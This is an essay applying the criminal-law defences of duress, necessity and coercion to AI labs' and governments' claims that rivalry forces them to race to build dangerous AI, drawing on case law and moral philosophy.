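# Competitive pressure, duress and necessity as excuses for racing to build AI

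## What racing developers say, and the kinds of defence it could be

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the appeal to rivals to justify building systems they call dangerous. They argue that if they held back, a rival company or country would get there first. Governments and frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, both use this argument to defend racing, which means developing more capable AI faster than one thinks safe in order not to fall behind a rival. Two defences in criminal law closely resemble it. Duress is the plea of someone who did wrong because of a threat that a reasonably firm person could not have resisted. Necessity is the plea of someone who broke a rule because that was the only way to prevent a greater harm. Whether racing could meet the conditions of either defence depends partly on what a developer claims, which varies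 from one developer to another.

In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. The best argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI, but he warned against letting that need become "an excuse for recklessness". He doubted that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and this is the work most likely to accelerate the field. Pachocki explained that the company believes it cannot stay at the frontier in any other way.

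Two days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the same appeal but expressed no doubts. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China were to pull ahead on AI.

### Who fears whom

Pachocki worries about no longer being among the leading developers, while Bessent worries about China. A defence that works for one worry may fail for the other, so it helps to separate the cases by who is afraid and of whom.

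Sometimes a lab fears other labs, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has explained this fear most carefully. The company once promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the third edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark PC Gamer repeated in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic admitted in the July 2026 version of the policy that this situation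 "has not yet arisen", and said only that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

Employees make the same appeal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees at several leading companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and that the signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, used the same comparison in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). He added that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that investors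 do not reward a company for slowing down. A lab that falls behind a rival may therefore lose both its influence over how safely the industry works and a great deal of money, and it is hard to tell from outside which concern is driving its decisions.

In other statements, the lab fears a state. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called building AI too fast "reckless" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), but held that not building it either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argued for slowing down but still rejected a pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This appeal carries more weight than one based on lost market share, because the feared loss is political and would fall on whole populations. It also raises a question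 of standing, since nobody elected a lab to protect democracy. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI, but also that they already have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient. A side that is well ahead can still fear being overtaken, but it has more room to slow down.

In Bessent's version, one state fears another. A government at least has some authority to decide which risks its own citizens run, but it has none over the citizens of other countries, who would share in any catastrophe. His "can't" also does not rule out dealings between the two governments. In November he announced a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", in which the two sides would share methods of testing models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed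 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump had agreed to this alert system in September. He also said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, under the same headline). That is a preference about what to protect, and stating it does not show that he lacked a choice.

### The charge

Any defence of the labs has to answer the charge that they knowingly expose people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent. Nobody sensible accuses them of intending to kill people, or of doing something certain to kill them. Curi and colleagues reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and personally put the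 odds above one in ten within a decade, but he insisted that the company was trying its best.

Imposing a risk can wrong people even if the harm never comes. A driver who takes a crowded street at twice the speed limit and hits nobody has still wronged the people on the pavement. A charge of imposing risk is easier for the labs to answer than a charge of killing would be, because people impose small risks on each other all the time and ordinary life would stop if they did not. But it is harder to answer in other respects, because the possible harm is enormous and the people exposed to it cannot opt out. A defender of the labs can fairly point out that these people may also benefit, from new medicines for instance, but the prospect of a benefit does not amount to consent to the risk.

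The charge also depends on what the developer believes. Someone who reasonably believes a model is safe and turns out to be wrong has made a mistake, whereas racing involves going ahead despite one's own judgment that the pace is too fast. Developers need to appeal to what their rivals are doing because they have made that judgment.

### Four answers to blame

People accused of a wrong can deny it, justify it, excuse it or plead in mitigation. These responses differ in how much the accused person concedes.

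A denial is a claim that the act was not wrong, even on its face. Amodei comes close to this when he argues that developers who make the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. A developer who truly believes its pace is safe is not racing, and this defence does not depend on rivals, because a safe pace is safe whatever they do.

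A justification concedes that the act is of a kind normally forbidden but holds that it was permissible in the circumstances, because the reasons for it were strong enough. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could leave the world less safe has this form. An excuse goes further and concedes that the act was wrong, all things considered. What it disputes is that the person is to blame, or fully to blame. Mitigation concedes the wrong and the blame as well, and asks only for less of the latter. It shades into what philosophers call a partial excuse, of which provocation, where it reduces murder to manslaughter, may be an example. (Small children and people who are not responsible agents at all have an exemption instead, which is of no use to a company full of researchers.)

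People who appeal to rivals tend to shift between these answers. When Bessent says "we can't", he uses the language of excuse, as though the United States had no choice. When he goes on to say that nothing else would matter if China won, he is weighing harms, which is the language of justification. A speaker may well believe both, but they need different evidence. The excuse needs evidence about the pressure and what anyone could have done under it, while the justification needs evidence about what would happen if the speaker stopped.

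No lab leader is on trial for racing, but criminal law offers useful distinctions because lawyers with opposing interests have spent centuries testing these pleas on hard cases and finding where they fail. Its verdicts do not automatically carry over to morality, since a legislature must consider things that do not bear on whether one person deserves blame, such as how a rule will work across thousands of cases.

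In the standard case of duress, a robber puts a gun to a passer-by's head and orders her to drive the getaway car. If she drives, she appears to be his accomplice, and what she does may well be wrong, because he may go on to hurt someone. Yet few people would blame her. In law, she has a defence if a "person of reasonable firmness", meaning someone of ordinary courage, would also have given way. Most lawyers classify duress as an excuse.

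A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's firewood to stay alive can plead necessity. Nobody threatened her, and she doesn't need to be forgiven for weakness, because she did what a sensible person should do. The owner lost a lock and some wood, which is a smaller harm than her death. This is why necessity is also called the defence of lesser evils, and why it usually counts as a justification.

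English law also recognises duress of circumstances, a defence between duress and necessity, in which the danger comes from the situation rather than from someone making demands. Suppose a man with a suspended licence is sitting in a parked car when a gang starts to smash the windows, and he drives off. Nobody ordered him to drive, but his defence works like the getaway driver's. He has to show that an ordinarily firm person in fear of death or serious injury would have done the same, not that driving was the lesser evil.

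The distinction between these doctrines has mattered in real cases. Francis Unger, a prisoner in Illinois, escaped and said he had done so to get away from threats of physical and sexual violence. In 1977 the state's Supreme Court treated the case as one of necessity rather than duress, because the threats were not meant to make him escape. By his account, he had chosen the lesser of two evils, and the court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider that defence. A rival lab is more like the men who threatened Unger than the robber who threatened the driver, because it doesn't demand that the other lab race and would presumably prefer that it stopped. On its face, the appeal to rivals is therefore closer to necessity or duress of circumstances than to ordinary duress.

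### Why the label matters

If a justified act was permissible, it is permissible again in the same circumstances, and other people may help with it. The next hiker may use the cabin too, and a passing skier may help her force the door. An excuse gives no such permission. The getaway driver is not to blame for driving at gunpoint, but she may not volunteer for the next robbery, and a friend who is not under threat may not help her by driving a second car. *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024), a paper on the theory of criminal law, notes the common view that outsiders may assist justified conduct but not merely excused conduct, and that they may use force to prevent excused conduct but not justified conduct.

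Whether racing to build AI is justified or only excused matters for the people who help. If racing is justified, an engineer who joins a racing lab, or an investor who pays for its computers, is helping with something permissible. If it is only excused, the excuse covers only the people who were under pressure, so an engineer with other job offers would need her own defence, as would the investor.

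The same paper also discusses an account on which justifications guide people before they act, while courts use excuses to decide how to treat them afterwards. When a company publishes a policy saying that it cannot commit to certain precautions unless its competitors take them too, it is claiming permission for future conduct. Only a justification could give it that permission, because the excuse of having given way under pressure applies to past conduct.

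The test of what outsiders may do is not perfectly reliable. In a case from the same paper, John comes home at night, hears a crash in the kitchen and reasonably mistakes his wife, who is preparing a surprise party, for a dangerous burglar. If permissibility depends on his evidence, he may shoot. But Sally, who knows who is in the kitchen, may surely stop him. So an outsider who knows more than the agent may sometimes interfere with an act that was permissible given the agent's evidence. Labs act on guesses about what their rivals are doing, so a government with better intelligence could be in Sally's position.

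### An unstable line

All this assumes that excuses and justifications are distinct, which some philosophers doubt. *Excuse, justification and collapse* begins with a mobster who threatens to slash your face unless you lie in court. You lie, and a court acquits you because of the threat. Most people would naturally say that the perjury was wrong but you had an excuse. But if sympathy is reason enough to withhold punishment, why shouldn't the law define the act more narrowly, as lying under a credible threat that many would fail to resist, and permit it? Redescribing acts in this way could turn every excuse into a justification.

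Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, challenges the standard view that certain considerations remove blame while leaving the act as wrong as it was. Bruno's example is Dudley, a grocer who fires a good employee because gangsters have threatened to beat him up unless he hires their relative. For Dudley to be fully excused, the threat must fall in what Bruno calls a "sweet spot", where it is grave enough to remove all blame but not so grave that firing the man becomes the right thing to do. Bruno doubts that the spot exists. Heبuilds on a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor can prescribe a drug that partly cures a skin complaint or try one of two others. She knows that one of those two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but not which is which. Clearly she should prescribe the partial cure, even though one of the others would in fact be better.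 Her ignorance changes what she ought to do, not just how we judge her afterwards. Bruno constructs parallel cases for duress and argues that a threat can also change what a person ought to do.

He does not claim to have refuted every possible full excuse, and he thinks we can still distinguish excuses from justifications, but not by asking whether the act was wrong. The 2024 paper defends the traditional distinction within criminal law. It argues that a legislature may weigh reasons one way when it decides what to prohibit, and that what we can fairly and humanely expect of a frightened person is a separate question. For morality, it concedes that no such general approach works, and that one probably has to start from a view about which acts are wrong.

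This is less of an obstacle for racing than it sounds, because the charge already contains such a view, namely that exposing people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent is wrong unless something outweighs the risk. Whether fear of a rival outweighs it is a separate question from whether we could fairly expect a lab's leaders to resist that fear. A lab that pleads "we had no choice" as an excuse is claiming to be in Dudley's sweet spot, where the fear is great enough to clear it of blame but too small to make its conduct right. Even if the excuse succeeds, it doesn't give the lab permission to train the next model in the same way.

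## Whether competition and strategic rivalry count as coercion

In 2017 Elon Musk said that AI companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor that raced would crush any that did not. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes him alongside the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, who took a harsher view. Greene called it selfish to cut corners on safety, since doing so raises the risk of a common harm for a better chance of private gain. Labs still say much the same as Musk. They have at least part of an excuse if they "have to" race in the way that a bank clerk has to open the safe for an armed robber, but very little excuse if they only mean it in the way that a shopkeeper has to match the prices across the street.

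Four cases help to tell these apart. A gunman orders an engineer to start training a dangerous model or be shot. An investor tells a lab she will stop funding it unless it releases its next model by spring. A rival lab is about to take the market. A hostile state may use AI to gain a decisive military lead.

### Threats and demands

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick holds that one party coerces another when he wants to stop her from doing something and credibly tells her that he will bring about a bad consequence if she does it, and she refrains partly for that reason. This is a threat rather than an offer because the consequence would leave her worse off than some baseline, which Nozick described as the normal or expected course of events. A gunman who says he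 will shoot someone for leaving a computer idle is making a threat, because people aren't normally shot for that. A travel agent who provides a holiday only to customers who pay is making an offer, because people don't normally get holidays for free.

The baseline for telling threats from offers can be hard to choose. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used the baseline the slave himself prefers, which makes it a threat.

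The investor's case is awkward for Nozick. If she has funded the lab every year, it may have come to expect the money, and relative to that expectation her ultimatum is a threat. But she never owed the lab anything, so relative to a moral baseline she is only stating her terms for investing again. The lab would prefer the baseline on which the money keeps coming, and Nozick's rule seems to select that one. This looks too generous to the lab, because the same reasoning implies that a wholesaler who had always given credit would coerce his customers if he started asking for cash.

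Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is still the standard work, used a moral baseline throughout. He held that a proposal coerces only if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The investor's proposal doesn't meet the first condition unless she has already promised the money. The gunman's clearly does, but whether it meets the second depends on what he demands, because a threat that entitles someone to sign a bad contract may not entitle her to commit murder. If the model could kill a great many people, even an engineer with a gun to her head might not be entitled to start the training run.

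Neither the rival nor the hostile state coerces the lab on either account, because neither demands that the lab race. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that almost all theorists think only a person or a group can coerce someone, not mere circumstances. A hostile state is a group of people, but it is not using its power to make anyone else train a model.

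Whether someone makes a demand matters morally, even though a person can be just as frightened without one. The getaway driver who obeys the robber can expect him not to shoot, so doing wrong makes her somewhat safer. A lab that races gets no such assurance from its rival, which goes on racing and may well speed up. The robber also takes on much of the blame for what the driver does, because he chose it and used her to do it. No rival chose for another lab to train a model before that was safe, so a lab that does this has nobody to pass the blame to.

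A state with a decisive lead could later make demands, and backing them with force would be coercion by any definition. A lab that races to prevent this is acting on a forecast of coercion. The forecast may be a good reason to act, but the lab has to support it with evidence about what the state is likely to do and how much difference the lab's own pace would make.

### Unfree choices without a coercer

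Robert Hale, an American law professor, thought coercion was far more common than this. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) argued that private property is a system of coercion. A factory owner can keep people out, and the state will enforce her decision, so she can set the terms on which she lets them in. Workers have the same sort of power over her when they withhold their labour. Hale later wrote in *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* that freedom of contract involved more coercion than people generally realised. On this view the investor does coerce the lab, and so does a rival that owns the chips the lab wants to use.

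Hale's account of coercion gives the labs little excuse for racing. He was careful to say that calling an act coercive did not condemn it, and for the same reason, calling it coercive cannot do much to excuse the person who gives in to it. If ordinary competition were enough, a dairy would be excused for watering down its milk because a competitor did. Critics add that Hale's reasoning would also apply to people's organs. Someone who keeps both her kidneys, with the law protecting her right to do so, narrows the options of a patient who needs one, but it would be strange to think that she coerces the patient in any sense that matters.

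Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, asks instead whether the choice was voluntary. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, she holds that we can't hold people responsible for a choice they made because they had no acceptable alternative. She judges what is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being, not by how the person feels about it. On her account, a choice can be involuntary even if nobody coerced the person, because poverty can leave someone without an acceptable alternative just as a gunman can.

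This is probably the most promising account for anyone who uses rivals as an excuse, but it doesn't excuse a lab that only fears losing its investors or its market. If an AI company failed, its founders would still have somewhere to live and enough to eat. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, repeats a story about a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance of AI ending life as we know it at 50%. Asked how he could keep helping to build it, he replied that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. He had an acceptable alternative, because he could have quit and lived a little less comfortably.

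Fear of a hostile state is a stronger excuse, because life under a conquering power could easily fall below any reasonable standard of well-being. But a lab that slows down would at most raise the probability of conquest, by an amount nobody can estimate with much confidence. Whether that makes slowing down unacceptable depends on the size of the increase. Under Olsaretti's test, the person's reason for acting also matters. A lab that would race just as hard without the hostile state is not racing because of it, however real the danger.

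People with no acceptable alternative usually accept bad terms for themselves, like a worker who takes a dangerous job because she would otherwise go hungry. Her choice may be involuntary, and we should hesitate to hold her to it, but it doesn't follow that she may pass the danger on to her neighbours. Kiener similarly argues that what counts as coercion for one purpose may not count for another. Someone who threatens to break your window unless you kill a stranger wrongfully interferes with you, but the threat doesn't excuse the killing.

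A defender of the labs could set these standards aside and appeal only to the strength of the pressure. Joel Feinberg comes close to this argument when he measures coercion by the pressure a person feels. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people have done terrible things for fame, wealth and love, and few of us think the strength of the temptation excuses them. Threats and temptations are unusually hard to separate in the AI industry because the market a lab fears losing to a rival is also the prize it hopes to win. A lab worth a trillion dollars may experience falling behind as a disaster, but much of what it stands to lose is money it has not yet made.

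### Force against a person

Criminal law defines coercion more narrowly than most of these philosophers do. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have borrowed from, defines duress in section 2.09, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *§702-231 Duress* follows its wording. Someone must have coerced the defendant by using or threatening "unlawful force against his person or the person of another", and the coercion must be such that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted it. The New York State Senate's *§ 40.00 Duress* is stricter, requiring unlawful *physical* force.

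Losing profits to a rival meets no part of this definition, because a rival who sells a better product uses no force, causes no bodily injury and breaks no law. The older common law also excluded such losses, since it required a threat of death or serious injury. *§ 23.01 General Principles*, part of a criminal law textbook, lists economic hardship among the threats that are not enough, along with damage to property and reputation. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* describes a real defendant, a chiropractor who said he had filed false medical claims because a gangster would otherwise kill him. If the gangster had threatened only to send his patients elsewhere, the chiropractor could not have pleaded duress.

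Moral judgment need not be quite as strict as the law. Losing a livelihood can frighten people more than a beating, and most of us would go easier on a small trader who broke a minor rule to avoid ruin. According to the commentary to Hawaii's statute, the defence exists because the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Most people would probably fudge a form to save their business, but it is much harder to believe that they would knowingly expose the whole world to a risk of catastrophe for the same reason.

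A lab can reply that it fears a hostile state gaining a decisive military lead, rather than a loss of profit, and that people who fear such a state fear for their lives and liberty. Amodei has this worry about authoritarian powers, and it deserves a separate answer.

The lab's reply is not frivolous. It fits duress of circumstances better than ordinary duress, because duress of circumstances does not require anyone to have made a demand. English law has also accepted fear of a state as the source of the danger. In *R v Abdul-Hussain*, the defendants had hijacked an aircraft to escape death at the hands of the Iraqi authorities, and the court held that people in such peril could rely on the defence if their response was reasonable and proportionate.

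A lab's claim of duress runs into trouble over what the lab fears and for whom. English courts require a fear of death or serious injury, and loss of liberty counts only partly, if at all. Official guidance on Britain's Bribery Act says that duress is very likely to be available to someone who pays to avoid losing life, limb or liberty, but this presumably refers to a traveller whom an official threatens to lock up, not a nation that may lose its form of government. The danger must also threaten the defendant, those close to him, or people for whose safety he could reasonably regard himself as responsible. A government can claim that responsibility for its citizens. The head of a private company can claim it for her employees and perhaps her users, but claiming it for the population of a continent is a stretch.

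American law has the opposite problem. The Model Penal Code covers threats to any other person, but not dangers that don't come from someone's threat. If a gunman orders a driver on a mountain road to run over an injured man, she can plead duress. If her brakes fail and she runs him over to avoid going off the cliff, she can't plead duress and would need another defence. A lab in the United States could therefore claim to fear for everyone's safety, but it would still have to show that someone was using threats to make it race.

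The wrong also has to be fairly directly connected to the danger. In the English case of *R v Cole*, a man robbed several building societies because a debt collector was threatening him. The debt collector wanted his money but had never told Cole to rob anyone. The Court of Appeal rejected the plea, partly because the link between the threats and the robberies was not direct enough. When a lab trains a more capable model than it thinks safe, the link to the threat of a foreign army is at least as indirect. A country that fears a rival's military lead can strengthen its own defences, restrict the rival's access to chips or negotiate, and the lab would have to explain why its next training run follows from the danger more directly than Cole's robberies did.

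Rivals, unlike blizzards, also respond to what we excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we are quick to excuse people who give in to threats, we make threats more profitable, whereas our standards don't affect the weather. Something similar happens in a race, even though nobody is making threats. Anyone who excuses American labs because they fear China must be ready to excuse Chinese labs because they fear the United States. Each side then has less reason to hold back, which makes the other's fear more reasonable.

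### Business pressure in court

Businesspeople have often told courts that they had no choice, and the most useful comparison is a case about the privatisation of Azerbaijan's state oil company in the 1990s. American prosecutors alleged that Viktor Kozeny, Frederic Bourke and others had paid Azerbaijani officials to encourage the sale and let them take part in it. Bourke argued that the officials had extorted the payments. Scheindlin (2008), in *United States of America v. Viktor Kozeny*, answered with an example from the Senate report on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. A person who pays to stop an oil rig from being dynamited is a victim of "true extortion" and lacks the corrupt intent that bribery requires. But someone who pays an official to enter a market or win a contract has made a conscious decision, because he could have walked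 away. A jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the Act and of making false statements (Scheindlin, 2009, *United States of America v. Viktor Kozeny and Frederic Bourke, Jr*).

The Act forbids bribes to retain business as well as bribes to obtain it, so it doesn't help labs to object that they are already in the market and only want to stay there. A better objection is that if Bourke had walked away, only he and his partners would have lost anything, while a careful lab that walks away may leave the field to careless ones. That may be true, but a lab that makes this argument is pleading necessity rather than coercion.

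American antitrust law doesn't accept this excuse either. In the 1930s, small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline were dumping it on the market at very low prices. A group of major oil companies organised a programme to buy up the surplus in the Midwest. When the government prosecuted them for fixing prices, they said that they had only removed a competitive evil. In *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let "the age-old cry of ruinous competition" serve as a defence. Accepting it would have required judges to decide in every price-fixing case whether competition had been too harsh and what a reasonable price would have been.

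The ruling covers only agreements to fix prices, and the oil companies conspired to weaken competition, whereas a racing lab gives in to it. It is relevant here because the Court addressed who may grant exceptions. Congress had provided a procedure for approving such schemes, but the companies had not obtained approval. The Court held that excusing them anyway would let volunteers set national policy in place of Congress and the officials it had chosen. A lab that decides for itself that competition has suspended its duty of care is in much the same position.

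The law gives some weight to economic pressure. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a ruling in a federal bribery and mail fraud case, Coar noted that the appeals court had hinted that economic coercion might be a defence to mail fraud, but the defendants' evidence did not show that their intent was innocent. In contract law, a party can sometimes escape an agreement it made under economic duress, but only if the pressure was illegitimate. In *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long*, one family refused to complete a share deal unless another family rewrote a guarantee, and the Privy Council treated this as mere commercial pressure. A successful plea of economic duress only undoes the agreement between the two parties and does not excuse either of them for injuring a third.

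### Whether a company can be under duress

The statutes refer to force against a "person" and to what a reasonably firm person could resist. The law treats companies as persons for many purposes, but a company has no body to injure and feels no fear. Bankruptcy does not kill the people who work at a firm, though it is sometimes described as the firm's death.

The words "the person of another" do leave room for a company to benefit from the defence. If kidnappers held a lab's engineers hostage and demanded that it release a dangerous model, the directors could plead the danger to the engineers, and it would seem harsh to convict the company for what the directors did. The oil rig example is similar, since the payer may well be a company and much of our sympathy is presumably for the crew. In both cases the company benefits only because people are in physical danger.

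One could still hold that companies can be coerced in a moral sense. They receive threats, weigh them and change course, and Nozick's conditions don't require the coerced party to have a body. But we excuse the getaway driver largely out of compassion for human weakness, because we know that terror leaves people little room to think. A board of directors, whose job is to deliberate, can take weeks over a decision, consult lawyers and ask for another report, so it has a much weaker claim to be excused on those grounds.

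Any excuse must therefore belong to individual officers, and the pressure on them is mostly economic. A chief executive who slows down may lose her job, and her shareholders may sue. Neither is a threat of force, and unlike the driver, she can resign. If a government ordered her to keep building or go to prison, her position would be much closer to the driver's. But if the order were lawful, the force behind it would be lawful too, and the Model Penal Code's defence would still not apply.

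## How much pressure a lab leader should be able to withstand

Even if falling behind a rival counted as a threat, a lab leader who gave in to it would still have to show that the pressure was more than anyone could fairly expect her to bear. The getaway driver who is told to drive or be shot can show this easily, because almost nobody would refuse. Whether the lab leader can show it too depends on why we excuse people under duress, and philosophers disagree about that.

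### Why duress excuses

Aristotle considered this problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, using the example of sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, but anyone with sense does it to save the ship and crew. Aristotle called such actions mixed, and thought them closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the sailors choose what to do at the time and could do otherwise. They need no pardon, since they chose well. He reserved pardon for someone who does what he shouldn't under pressure beyond what human nature can endure. He also thought that a person should die rather than do certain things, and found it absurd that a character in Euripides claimed he was forced to kill his mother.

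By this standard a lab leader has little excuse, because many founders have endured the loss of a company. But the standard may be too strict, since we don't blame people who break under torture even though a few hold out.

The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin defend a more forgiving account, the fair-opportunity view, on which people are responsible for what they do if they can recognise and act on moral reasons and have a fair chance to use that ability. Terror can take away that chance, as in Agule's example in *Distinctive Duress* of someone who reveals a secret under questioning so abusive that he can no longer think clearly. A chief executive who plans a training run months ahead, by contrast, has had time to think about her decision.

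People can also stay calm at gunpoint and give in deliberately, and many of us would still excuse them. Rosen and Baron (2014), in *Symposium III*, debated such cases, starting with that of a real soldier whose commanders forced him to help massacre civilian prisoners. Rosen argued that someone can give in wrongly and freely without showing "an insufficiently good will", because even a thoroughly decent person is not always moved to do what he knows he ought to. Baron (2014), in *Culpability, Excuse, and the ‘Ill Will’ Condition*, doubted the underlying principle that an act is blameworthy only if it shows too little concern for the people it affects.

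Rosen and Baron's disagreement matters for labs, whose staff often stress how much they care. When Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, he was presumably sincere. On Rosen's principle, enough concern for the people at risk would clear the company of blame. If Baron is right to doubt the principle, a developer could care a great deal about those people and still be to blame for endangering them. Even Rosen's principle has limits, because it is hard to imagine someone who cared enough about other people giving in to save a share price, though he might give in to save his own life.

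A different approach is based on character. We sometimes excuse people who knew exactly what they were doing and did no good overall. In *Duress*, Finkelstein argues that we do so because they acted from traits we approve of, such as loyalty and prudence. Finkelstein rejects the ideas that duress makes an act the lesser evil or makes it involuntary.

Agule's own theory also begins with good character. Nobody can attend to everything, so a good parent notices her own children's needs sooner than other children's, and sometimes this leads her astray. Agule imagines Abra, a mother in a peaceful country with few opportunities, who submits false papers to move her children up the queue for visas. She thinks it over for several weeks, so panic has not clouded her judgment. She acts wrongly, because the other families in the queue need the visas just as much. Agule still gives her a defence, which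 he calls distinctive duress. Her mistake comes from the kind of mind we want parents to have, and we can't reasonably expect someone with such a mind to avoid it every time.

This theory helps a lab leader the most, because it requires neither a threat of violence nor a loss of self-control. She could argue that a good leader is devoted to her company and colleagues, and that this devotion makes her slower to respond to the interests of strangers. But Agule's defence only works if we should want someone in that role to be partial in that way. We want parents to favour their children, but we don't want people building a dangerous technology to focus more on their rivals than on the danger. Several lab leaders have also written long essays about the danger, so they have not overlooked it.

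A lab's good record does little to excuse it for racing. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa points out in *The Power of Excuses* that someone who betrays a secret can't excuse herself by saying she is usually discreet, because an excuse depends on her state of mind when she did it. A company that has been careful for years still has to explain why it went too fast this time.

### The person of reasonable firmness

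Courts avoid choosing between these theories by asking whether a person of reasonable firmness would also have given way. In *R v Graham*, the English Court of Appeal held that this person must be sober and share the defendant's characteristics. If every characteristic counted, the test would be useless, because a timid defendant would only have to show that other timid people would have given in. In *R v Bowen*, the court therefore accepted age, pregnancy, serious physical disability, recognised mental illness and possibly sex, but refused to count being unusually timid or easily led. The Model Penal Code similarly counts a defendant's size, strength, age and health but not her temperament.

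Most of the reasons a particular lab leader might find competition unbearable are matters of temperament. She may be fiercely ambitious, terrified of becoming irrelevant, or convinced that nobody else can be trusted with the technology. These traits may explain why she raced, and they are probably common among founders of AI companies, but the imagined person of reasonable firmness does not share them.

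The test is how much pressure a person can fairly be expected to resist, which can be more than most people would resist. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* encourages treating the test as a question about what most people would do, but most people sometimes behave badly under pressure. In the first of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 26 of 40 volunteers followed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. The result makes us more sympathetic to those volunteers and less sure of ourselves, but it hardly shows that it was unfair to expect them to stop.

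The difference matters for AI because a survey of frontier labs would find nearly all of them racing. If the standard were what most lab leaders do, each of them could cite the others, and racing would become easier to excuse as it spread. A "reasonable" standard avoids this because it depends on how much firmness people are entitled to demand of one another, which can be more than they usually get.

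We are not entitled to demand heroism from a lab leader. Agule explains that Rosen distinguishes the basic decency we require of each other from a perfect commitment to morality, which we don't require. How much pressure we can require someone to withstand also depends on what giving in would do to others. A reasonably firm person might forge a signature to avoid a broken arm, but she should not poison a reservoir to avoid one. Someone whose decisions endanger everyone alive therefore has to withstand much more pressure than someone whose decisions might cost an insurer some money.

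### Soldiers, sailors and chief executives

Some jobs raise the standard further. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses a person who breaks the law to avert an imminent danger to the life, limb or liberty of herself, a relative or someone else close to her. It withdraws the excuse if one could reasonably expect her to accept the danger, in particular because she stood in a "special legal relationship". German lawyers apply these words to soldiers, police officers, firefighters and ships' crews. A passenger who shoves someone aside to reach the last lifeboat may have an excuse where a sailor would not. The code even allows a judge to reduce the sentence of some people who should have accepted a danger, but not of those whose special duty required it. (Most German lawyers agree that even a soldier need not accept certain death.)

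Finkelstein thought that section 35 and section 34, which deals with justified necessity, pointed to a more sensible approach than that of English and American law. Section 35 makes explicit that what we may ask of people depends partly on the position they hold, which the "person of reasonable firmness" test leaves vague.

A lab leader has no special legal relationship of this kind. She took no oath, and no statute requires her to put the public's safety before her own interests. But the words "in particular" leave room for other cases, and the reasons for expecting more of soldiers and sailors largely apply to her. Most of them chose the work, and so did she. Anthropic's founders, for instance, left OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company. A better explanation is that other people depend on soldiers and sailors and can't protect themselves. Unlike choice alone, this explains why conscripts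 have the same duties as volunteers. People depend on labs in the same way, and labs have invited them to. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic said shortly before September 2026 that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Nobody is asking a lab leader to face death, so she can't excuse herself by saying that, unlike a soldier, she never trained for it or agreed to it. A closer comparison is the captain of a ferry whose owner wants to sail with a damaged hull because a competitor's boat is already loading. If the captain refuses, she may lose her job, and the passengers may cross on the other boat anyway. We still expect her to refuse, because the owner pays her to judge whether the ship is fit to sail, and her judgment would be worth very little if she gave it up whenever it put her job at risk. The same applies to the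 chief executive of a lab, who is better paid, has more control over when to go ahead, and is responsible for many people who never agreed to take the risk.

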